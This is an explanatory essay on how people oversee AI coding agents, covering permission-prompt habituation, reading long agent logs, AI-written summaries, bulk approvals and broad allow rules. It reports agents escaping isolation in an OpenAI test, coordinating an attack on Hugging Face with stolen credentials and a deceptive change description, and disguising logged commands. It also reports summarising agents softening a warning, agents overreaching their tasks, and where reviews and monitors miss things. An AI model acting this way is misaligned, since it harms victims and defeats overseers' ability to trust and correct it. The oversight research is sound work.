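In the same post, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and suggests that many users click through by reflex. The experiment provides some support for that explanation, but the approval rate alone is almost no evidence for it.

Suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action. A perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous actions would then approve 99.9% of prompts, more than the real users do. The next two reviewers are far from equal, yet both have an approval rate of 97%:

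| | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped | Prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 90% | 2.9% | 97.0% |
| Careless reviewer | 5% | 3.0% | 97.0% |

The careful reviewer stops 18 times as many dangerous actions, but only one prompt in 1,000 involves such an action, so this changes the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both reviewers refuse most often for reasons other than danger. A developer may refuse a harmless command because it is slow, or because she wants the agent to try another approach.

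The approval rate has risen from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier post, so users now refuse fewer than half as many prompts. Users may have grown more careless, but better agents would also raise the rate, because they propose fewer commands that users don't want. The mix of people and prompts may also have changed, for instance if the most demanding users moved to auto mode and no longer answered prompts. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, which shows that they can object when they see a reason to. But a plan leaves far more to disagree with than a single command, so users should not necessarily reject commands as often.

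An approval rate becomes useful when combined with other data on how reviewers respond. Anthropic could, for example, report how often people refuse commands that its classifier flags as dangerous, and how long they take to answer each kind of prompt. A user who approves everything in under a second is almost certainly not reading the prompts, while one who spends two seconds on a test run and twenty on a deletion is probably paying attention to the riskier command, even if she approves both.

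### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

A session with a coding agent may last an hour or two, but people also review agents' work over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied this longer-term reviewing using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add its changes to a project. A person can approve the request, ask for changes or comment.

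Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. About half the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

When the researchers divided all the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time, they found a larger difference:

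| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

These figures pool the reviews of different people. If the groups reflect how many reviews a person had already written, the last tenth comes mostly from the people who reviewed the most, and they may have been more lenient from the start. The rise of 6.7 percentage points is more reliable evidence of change because it is measured within the same people.

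The median time from opening a pull request to its review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This figure includes the time each request spent waiting, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers built up a backlog and spent less time inspecting each request.

#### Could the code have improved?

Rising approval would make sense if the agents were writing better code, and all four main agents in the analysis received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they looked for indirect evidence. The typical size of a pull request stayed the same, which suggests that the agents weren't just attempting easier jobs. Approval also tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, whereas improvements to an agent should have raised approval among all reviewers at about the same time. But reviewers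 gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs suit an agent and given it more of those.

The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. This rules out a general drop in standards, but the rate for agents may have risen because their code improved.

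Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rate rose the most also tended to be the ones whose comments fell the most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting just as closely. This argument treats comments as a measure of inspection. However, people mostly comment on code when they find something to discuss, so the drop in comments could also come from reviewers who trust the agents and still read every line, but find less to discuss because the code has improved.

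A follow-up could settle the matter by checking how often approved code later needed bug fixes or was reversed. If that rate did not increase as reviewers approved more requests, they were right to object less. If it did, they were letting through problems they used to catch.

### What practitioners say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people directly. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, and they turned the answers into a survey, which 115 others completed. The 107 who might have seen permission requests answered the questions about them:

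| Statement about permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

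One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept resembling one another, and "after that, I stopped caring". This is consistent with habituation. Others gave different reasons. One approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another complained of having to click every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time. Several paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, which isn't necessarily careless, since a mistake there does less damage.

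Saving attention for risky requests works only if the practitioners recognise the risk at a glance. They look more closely at a command that contains the word "delete". The developer's prompt said "Apply the pending migration", which didn't sound dangerous, and she was expecting a migration, so she had neither of the two most common reasons to take extra care.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that these answers pose a problem for proposed permission systems that learn from a user's past decisions and then decide for her. If many of those decisions came from habit or a deadline, the system will learn to approve things the user never chose to allow. The same concern applies when a user saves a standing rule just to get rid of a prompt.

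The survey can't show how common carelessness is because the respondents were volunteers from the researchers' contacts and online communities, and they reported on their own behaviour. People who have stopped noticing prompts are unlikely to know how often this happens, and Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably underestimates the share who have become less careful. Seventy per cent of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but nobody has compared such answers with what the same people do when a dangerous prompt appears.

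### Habituation, fatigue or justified trust

The studies of agents found declining scrutiny but couldn't establish why it declined. Three explanations make different predictions about what would bring it back:

| | Habituation | Fatigue | Trust in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reduces scrutiny | Similar prompts, many times | Long or demanding work | A good record of past actions |
| A prompt with a new look | Restores it | Helps little | Helps little |
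| A rest from all prompts | Restores part of it | Restores it | Makes no difference |
| A new agent with no record | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Restores it |

An experimenter could test these predictions by having everyone answer 50 harmless prompts, followed by one containing a dangerous command. One group would see the dangerous prompt in a new design, a second would see it after a 20-minute break, a third would see it after learning that a different agent had taken over, and a fourth would see it with nothing changed. Because any announcement might make people more attentive, the other groups should also see an irrelevant message of the same size. If only the group with the new design caught more dangerous commands than the fourth group, habituation would be the likely cause.

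More than one group might improve, because the causes can act together. In the app-store experiment, students became less careful even when the warnings kept changing, but their care declined much more when the warnings stayed the same, which suggests that more than one cause was at work.

Such an experiment would need about 105 people per group, each shown one dangerous command, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a recovery from 5% to 17%, the two rates that Anthropic reported. Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been more than enough for all four groups. Detecting a partial recovery would take more people.

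Even if trust turned out to be the cause, an experiment of this kind couldn't show that the trust was justified, because that depends on the agent's real error rate and the harm an error does. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and always reveals any danger. If a missed danger takes 100 minutes to put right, reading saves time overall when more than one prompt in 600 is dangerous. A developer whose agent asks to do something dangerous once in 1,000 prompts could then reasonably stop reading. But if a missed danger takes four working weeks to put right, as losing the customer notes might, reading saves time even at one danger in 50,000 prompts. The same developer could therefore reasonably approve the same agent's commands unread on a test database but not on the live one, and she can't tell from her past approvals which one she is connected to.

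## How reviewers read a long agent log

A colleague who opens the shop's log after the session chooses what to read, so she may never see the warning in entry 43.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research of people making such choices. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It shows its plan, describes each action in text, saves screenshots and ends with a summary headed "Final Answer".

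### Starting from the answer

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe files and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

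These are joint failures of a person and an agent, so they don't show what share of the agent's errors people overlooked. The aquarium task gives a better idea. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

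Four of the 12 participants focused on the final result instead of the record of steps. Another four checked further only if something in the output looked unlikely or wrong. Three had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to look into them. One of them saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Most participants found the record wordy and repetitive, which gave them a reason not to read it.

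Reading the answer first saves time, and it works when an error makes the answer look odd. A saving of $40,000 on aquarium passes would prompt a reader to check the details. But an estimated youth price produces a believable total, so the reader has no reason to check. The shop's log has the same problem. Its last visible result is 212 passing tests, so a colleague who opens the details only when the outcome looks wrong would never read entry 43.

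Reading the log closely isn't always enough either. In the one failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

### Why a sensible process makes a wrong result convincing

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary briefly described the result and how the agent reached it, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the result of each finished task was correct. Each design came with three tasks, two with wrong results, and the full log was always on the screen.

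| Summary design | Wrong results caught | Correct results accepted | Average time on a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The percentages for wrong results match 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each design had its own tasks, so the specification's tasks may have had easier errors. People also spent longest on the specification and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Some of the specification's advantage could come from this extra reading.

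The gap between the other two designs may reflect more caution rather than a better ability to tell correct results from wrong ones. People who used the citation summary caught more wrong results than people who used the flowchart, but they also rejected two correct results out of 12 instead of one. In signal detection terms, d′ (the ability to tell correct from wrong) is about 1 for both designs, and only the criterion (the readiness to reject a result) differs. There are too few judgments for this to be more than a hint.

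The explanations people wrote are more informative than the scores. Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong result at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one of them wrote that the steps "seem logical". This reasoning fails because an agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly. For example, a flowchart box for reading a hiking trail's reviews looks the same whether or not the agent read them correctly.

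Looking at the process does help when a step is missing. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required it to do. But no step was missing from the shop's log. The agent checked for pending migrations, applied them and ran the tests again, as a careful programmer would. Its mistake was to do this while connected to the wrong database, which a flowchart of the session would probably not show.

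Evidence on the screen could reassure people in the same way. Four participants accepted wrong results because they could see supporting material, and some didn't open every screenshot when several supported the same point. But with the process hidden, several participants found the specification hard to follow because they couldn't tell where its items belonged in the agent's work.

### Faster review and misplaced confidence

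In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the original. Half the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

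Overall accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one. The published averages are detailed enough to work out the number of judgments behind them:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) when accepting a correct result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
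| Confidence (1–7) when accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. They were slightly more accurate with the new one only because they rejected two fewer correct results. With the new interface, they caught errors about 40 seconds sooner, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that they were right.

With the original interface, people were less confident in the wrong results they accepted than in the correct ones. A company could have asked for confidence scores and sent the doubtful cases to another reader. The difference in confidence disappeared with the new interface, so the scores would no longer help identify mistakes.

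These results come from only 12 people. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and speed both include no effect, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Many participants also used the web to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's account, so readers saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. In the shop's log, an agent that mistakenly reported using the test copy would have received a tick for "runs on the test database". Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and to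 miss errors elsewhere.

### Which part of a long list gets attention

Researchers have done larger studies of code review, in which people work through a long list of changes. GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, so a file's name determines how early a reviewer reaches it. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of a file's position in *First Come First Served*, using project records and an experiment.

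The records covered 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one comment from a person. In pull requests with up to ten files, files nearer the end of the list received fewer comments (a correlation of −0.20). The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. Test files attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet.

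Comments are an indirect measure of attention, so Fregnan and colleagues also asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. They hid one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One defect, an unchecked corner case, denied some customers a discount they were due. The other, a missing `break` statement, overcharged British customers for shipping.

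| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the corner-case defect to the end cut the odds of finding it by 64%. The difference for the missing `break` was small enough to be chance, and the experiment doesn't explain why one defect depended on position more than the other. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

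Afterwards, about three-quarters of the participants said the position of the defect had made no difference to them. Developers seem more willing to acknowledge the risk in general. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes a survey of 1,355 developers in which 64% were worried that alphabetical order makes them miss bugs or unsure whether it does. A company that asks its reviewers whether they read the end of a log as carefully as the beginning may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

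#### Does position lead to more bugs?

Rahman and colleagues tested whether reviewers miss more bugs in later files, using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it was a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position had a missed bug. The association between position and bugs was very weak, and the size of the change could explain some of it, since only a large pull request has a thirtieth file. The method also assumes that any such fix corrects a bug the earlier review missed. Position clearly affects what reviewers look at, but these records are poor evidence that it causes them to miss many more bugs.

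The number of files was more strongly linked to attention. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so comments may not be a good measure of scrutiny, including in the seven-month study of people who reviewed agents' pull requests.

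#### From files to log entries

Reviewers don't always follow the order on the screen. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) searched GitHub reviews for signs of other orders, such as starting with the largest change. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that 44.6% of reviewers don't go through files alphabetically, often starting instead with large changes, tests or files that the description mentions.

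Log readers have even more freedom, since many start with the final answer. Whichever end they start from, they may tire or stop before they reach the middle, whereas people in the experiments on primacy and recency had seen every item. A colleague who starts at the top of the shop's log is most alert during entries in which the agent only reads files. One who starts at the bottom sees the passing tests first and may feel no need to go further.

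### After the first problem

A long log can contain several warnings, and finding one may make the next easier to miss. Radiologists have studied this effect for more than 50 years. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review the research in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*. They describe the same effect in laboratory tasks, where people who have found one letter T are more likely to overlook another.

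Radiologists first called these misses satisfaction of search, because they thought a person who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. Later experiments by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues contradicted that explanation, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and many researchers now prefer the neutral name subsequent search misses. Whether people stop looking too soon is still an open question. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid faint happy and angry faces in photographs of natural scenes. Each scene held a face that was easy to see, one that was hard to see, or both. They report evidence that people did stop too soon, but describe the results of earlier tests as mixed.

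The size of the effect is also in doubt. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual measure of how well people detect a second target is biased and can produce the effect where none exists. When they corrected for this in two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant.

Suppose entry 12 of the shop's log had included a notice that a software package was out of date. A colleague might find it, write it down and close the log, thinking she was done. If she stops early like this, a count such as "1 of 2 warnings opened" should help, because she would see that one warning remains. If she reads on but has become worse at noticing warnings, the count would help less unless it also took her to the remaining one.

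The code-review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the effect is large in text. Of the 52 people who found the corner case, 26 (50%) also found the missing `break`, compared with 24 of the 54 (44%) who missed the corner case. Finding one defect had no detectable effect on finding the other. This is only a partial test, because skilled reviewers should find more of both defects, which could hide some harm from the first find. A better test would give some people a log with one warning and others the same log with an extra warning before it.

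Seeing a warning that someone else has already pointed out may help reviewers look for similar problems. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and co-workers in which participants saw an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. The comment reminded them to look for a kind of bug they usually ignored, and it didn't make them overlook other kinds.

People can also miss a problem because they are looking for a different kind of problem. *How did I miss that?* uses the example of a radiologist who looks for pneumonia and misses a cancer. This can happen when the cancer is the only thing wrong in the image, so an earlier find can't explain the miss. The shop example fits this pattern better than it fits subsequent search misses, because a colleague who opens the log to see whether the delivery fields work is looking for faulty code, and entry 43 concerns lost data.

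### Interfaces that help readers find things

A better display can make a log much quicker to use when the reader knows what she wants from it. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built an interface that visually separates an agent's reasoning, its tool requests and the responses. It also has a timeline of how long each activity took and a commands-only view. They compared it with the standard dashboard for the same agent.

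Eight people each studied one log in AgentGUI and another in the dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each, such as what files the agent had produced or how it had divided its time. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. One person's score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average, and the other seven averaged about 84%.

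The gain in speed is large for a change of layout, but the test was easier than a real review because Zhao and colleagues supplied the questions and some guidance on where in the interface to look. A colleague asked "Which database did action 44 change?" would find entry 43 quickly in almost any interface. In a real review, she would have to think of the question herself. This may be why AgentGUI improved accuracy while the Microsoft interface did not help people catch more wrong results, although both studies were too small to settle it.

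#### Software that suggests what to check

An AI monitor could point reviewers to the decisions they should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can pick out the decisions in an agent's work that a user should verify. One test used 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The researchers cut off each record just before the objection and asked the model to name the decision and point to the evidence for it. In one example, an agent tidying up after a session planned to delete saved data that the user needed to keep.

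Sun and colleagues also tried reorganising the record before the model read it. Their method uses fixed rules to join each user request with the actions that followed and the agent's response, then groups related activities. In the shop example, this would put the developer's request for delivery fields next to the removal of the note column, making it easier to see that she had never asked for the removal.

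The eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision when they read the ordinary record. With the reorganised record, seven of the eight improved, and the scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. At these scores, a user who checked only what a model suggested would leave many important decisions unchecked.

These scores are for AI models and don't show whether people would review better with such suggestions. The sessions also came from users who had noticed a problem and complained, so the test leaves out decisions that everyone missed, which may well be harder to spot.

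Another of their tests avoids this weakness because the researchers planted the problems themselves. They changed a program in five ways that contradicted its written requirements, but it still passed every existing test. A reader who relies on a line such as "212 passed" would have no reason to suspect any of the changes.

### When nobody can read the whole record

A determined colleague could read all 60 entries in the shop's log. In July 2026, during a hacking test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers tried to work out what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems,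 and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent logs and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Many of the logs were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. If the logs averaged only a million tokens, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them.

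#### Searching and sampling

OpenAI first gave them about 285 logs, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address. OpenAI found a later set of 1,196 logs with a simpler search. The agents had used a storage area as their message board and began their messages with "zz", so OpenAI searched for the name of that area followed by those letters.

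A keyword search finds only what the searcher knows to look for, so the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the logged action that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check couldn't reveal agents that never posted on the board, and METR found that some communication took place elsewhere.

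Random sampling suits this purpose because it estimates how complete a collection is without relying on anyone's guess about what matters, but it is a poor way to find a rare event. If one log entry in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 entries has only about a 10% chance of including one. A colleague who read six random entries from the shop's log would have the same chance of seeing entry 43. A search for "WARNING" would take her straight to it, but would fail if the tool had printed only "connected to shop-production".

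Searching and sampling both depend on the log being accurate. METR estimates that in about 7% of the logs, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran. The researchers found only small experiments that were easy to recognise, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

#### Handing the reading to AI

The researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. These agents searched the records for patterns and picked out short passages for people to inspect. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard for the researchers to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

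The researchers checked what they could, but some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

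### How a summary can soften a warning

The same investigation produced a summary that METR calls substantially misleading. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised this log didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

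The researchers then had another analysis agent review the episode. This second agent suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. Participants in the Microsoft studies made a similar mistake when they relied on the agent's own account and accepted a wrong result because its steps sounded reasonable.

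METR saw no outright lie from either analysis agent, so a check for false statements might not have caught the problem. A summary of the shop's log could have the same fault: "The agent applied a pending migration to remove a redundant column." The agent did apply the migration and did call the column redundant, but the summary doesn't mention the live database or the 41,280 customer notes.

Summaries can also leave out what an agent failed to find. One participant in the Microsoft comparison of summary designs ranked the specification highest because it showed what the agent couldn't find. The participant thought the flowchart and the citation summary conveyed more confidence than the agent's work justified. If a summary gives a final price without mentioning that the agent couldn't find a youth price, the reader can't know that the agent estimated part of it.

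Making the full log available only partly helps, because people seldom consult it. In the same comparison, participants consulted the original record 14 times in about 105 judgments, although it was on the screen throughout. Readers are therefore likely to miss a warning that the summary omits.

METR's example is one case that the researchers happened to catch, so it doesn't show how often AI summaries soften a warning. A company could measure this by planting warnings in a set of logs and having its usual model summarise them. It could then count how many summaries state what the agent destroyed, how much of it, and whether anyone can recover it. A summary that mentions only "a database change" should count as a miss, because it gives a reader no reason to open the log.

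## How people approve many actions at once

Two of the shop developer's nine decisions, accepting the plan and saving a rule for test runs, covered 32 of the agent's 60 actions. Bulk approvals like these spare people many of the repeated prompts they would otherwise learn to ignore. But people who approve in bulk either decide before they know what each action will be or have many actions to check at once.

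### Four forms of bulk approval

| Form | What the person sees | What she authorises | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a plan | A written proposal | The work, and a permission mode for doing it | The agent's steps, as it learns more about the task |
| Approving a selected list | One row per action or change | Every selected row | Little, if the rows are exact |
| Allowing a type of action for a session | Usually one example | Later actions of that type until the session ends | What those later actions are |
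| Setting a standing rule | A pattern or category | Every match, in future sessions too | The project, and what a matching command does |

#### Accepting a plan

In Claude Code, accepting a plan also sets the permission mode for the work that follows. Anthropic's documentation lists two ways to accept. The first normally starts auto mode, and the second has the user approve each edit. Where auto mode isn't available, the first option is instead "Yes, auto-accept edits". If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option turns off nearly all further prompts. A developer who always picks the first option could therefore accept similar plans on two days and get very different supervision.

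When Claude Code is set to accept edits automatically, it won't stop an edit just because the plan didn't mention it. At entry 42, for instance, the shop's agent could remove the note column without a permission prompt.

#### Approving a list

A list can show changes an agent has made that haven't taken effect yet. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, an experimental filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate area and then shows the user which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. A list of changed files is more informative than a list of commands, because a command's text often doesn't reveal which files it will affect.

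Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so they stayed in the list for the user to judge. A person might well accept them for the same reason. YoloFS also wouldn't have saved the customer notes, because it holds back changes to files, and the migration changed a live database.

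#### Allowing a type of action for a session

A permission can allow more than its name suggests. In Claude Code, the "accept edits" mode also accepts seven common shell commands inside the project folder, including `rm`. A user who turns it on may not realise that she has also allowed the agent to delete files.

A session can also last longer than a user expects. In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when users reopened them from the app's history.

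#### Setting a standing rule

A small change in a rule's text can greatly change what it allows. In Anthropic's documentation, for example, `git log *` allows only commands that begin with `git log`, while `git *` allows every git command, including those that discard unsaved work. If a user picks "don't ask again" for several commands joined together, Claude Code can save up to five rules at once.

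Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. But the prompt shows a command pattern, and what a matching command does can change. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file names, and an agent with permission to edit files can usually change that script. A rule the developer approved for a harmless test suite in March could therefore allow something quite different in June. She can list her rules with the `/permissions` command and remove any she no longer wants, but she gets no reminder to do so in her ordinary work.

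### Finding one dangerous row among forty

Suppose an agent presents a list of 40 changes, one of them dangerous, and the reviewer has to open a row to see what it does. If she opens 5 rows at random and then approves the list, she has a 5/40, or 12.5%, chance of having seen the dangerous one. She would have to open 36 rows for a 90% chance. If two rows were dangerous, the chance that her five include at least one would be 24%.

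Sorting the list by risk could help a great deal. A reviewer who opens only the top five rows is certain to see the dangerous one if the software ranks it among them, but she will miss it if it is ranked thirtieth. In that case, she would have done better to choose five rows at random. Opening the top five beats random choice whenever the score puts the dangerous row there more than 12.5% of the time, which any sensible score should easily do.

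A score can still fail repeatedly on the same kind of action. One based on words such as "delete" would rank the removal of a temporary file above `npm run migrate` every week. Suppose each of 20 weekly lists has 40 rows, including one dangerous migration that the score always ranks below the top four. A reviewer who opened five random rows a week would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one of those migrations. As a compromise, she could open the top four rows and one random row from the other 36, which would give her a 43% chance.

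Position probably also matters in an unsorted list. Fregnan and colleagues found that code reviewers commented less on files near the end of a list, so a dangerous action in the fortieth row may get less attention than one in the first. But their participants were reviewing code, and someone who can approve a whole list with one click may not read any of it.

All these figures are chances that the reviewer sees the dangerous row. If she recognises the danger in three out of four cases when she opens that row, a 12.5% chance of seeing it gives her about a 9% chance of recognising the danger.

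### Rejected plans and broad allow rules

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Anthropic suggests this is because users examine plans more closely. That may be right, but the gap doesn't show that they are better at catching dangers in plans.

Users ordinarily ask for any change to a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", the option for rejecting it. A user who wants a different file name or a shorter plan might do this several times before accepting, and each time counts as another rejected plan. A 39% rejection rate means about 64 rejections for every 100 accepted plans.

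The number of decisions in a plan could explain the whole gap in objection rates between plans and prompts. Suppose users object to 3% of decisions, whether in a plan or a prompt. A plan with 16 independent decisions would then draw at least one objection 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if users looked at each decision no more carefully than at a prompt.

To compare the safety of plans and prompts, Anthropic would have to put the same dangerous step into some of each, then count how often users stopped it and how often they raised false alarms. Even that test would miss dangers that appear only after a user accepts the plan, such as the shop's migration.

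#### How far the rules reach

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. A rule for `python *` lets the agent do almost anything, because the agent can write a Python script that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

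Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. Nearly half of active users have a rule this broad under the first reading, and about a quarter (48% of 49.5%) under the second. Anthropic also says the share is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Other shortcuts are common too. About 62% of users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Some of these users may work in a sandbox, and the figures don't measure damage.

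A broad rule removes much more protection when the person who would otherwise have answered the prompts is a careful reviewer. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, so someone like them would lose little.

Auto mode suspends the broadest rules without deleting them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who turns off auto mode to supervise a delicate job herself may therefore bring back an old `python *` rule that lets Python commands run without her review.

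### An experiment with rules people wrote themselves

Ideally, people would set limits calmly before the agent starts, and the software would apply those limits when they are busy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and other errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

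One group allowed or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model had allowed some actions in advance and left 10 for the person to decide, including all 7 overreach actions. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

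| | Approved every action | AI review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

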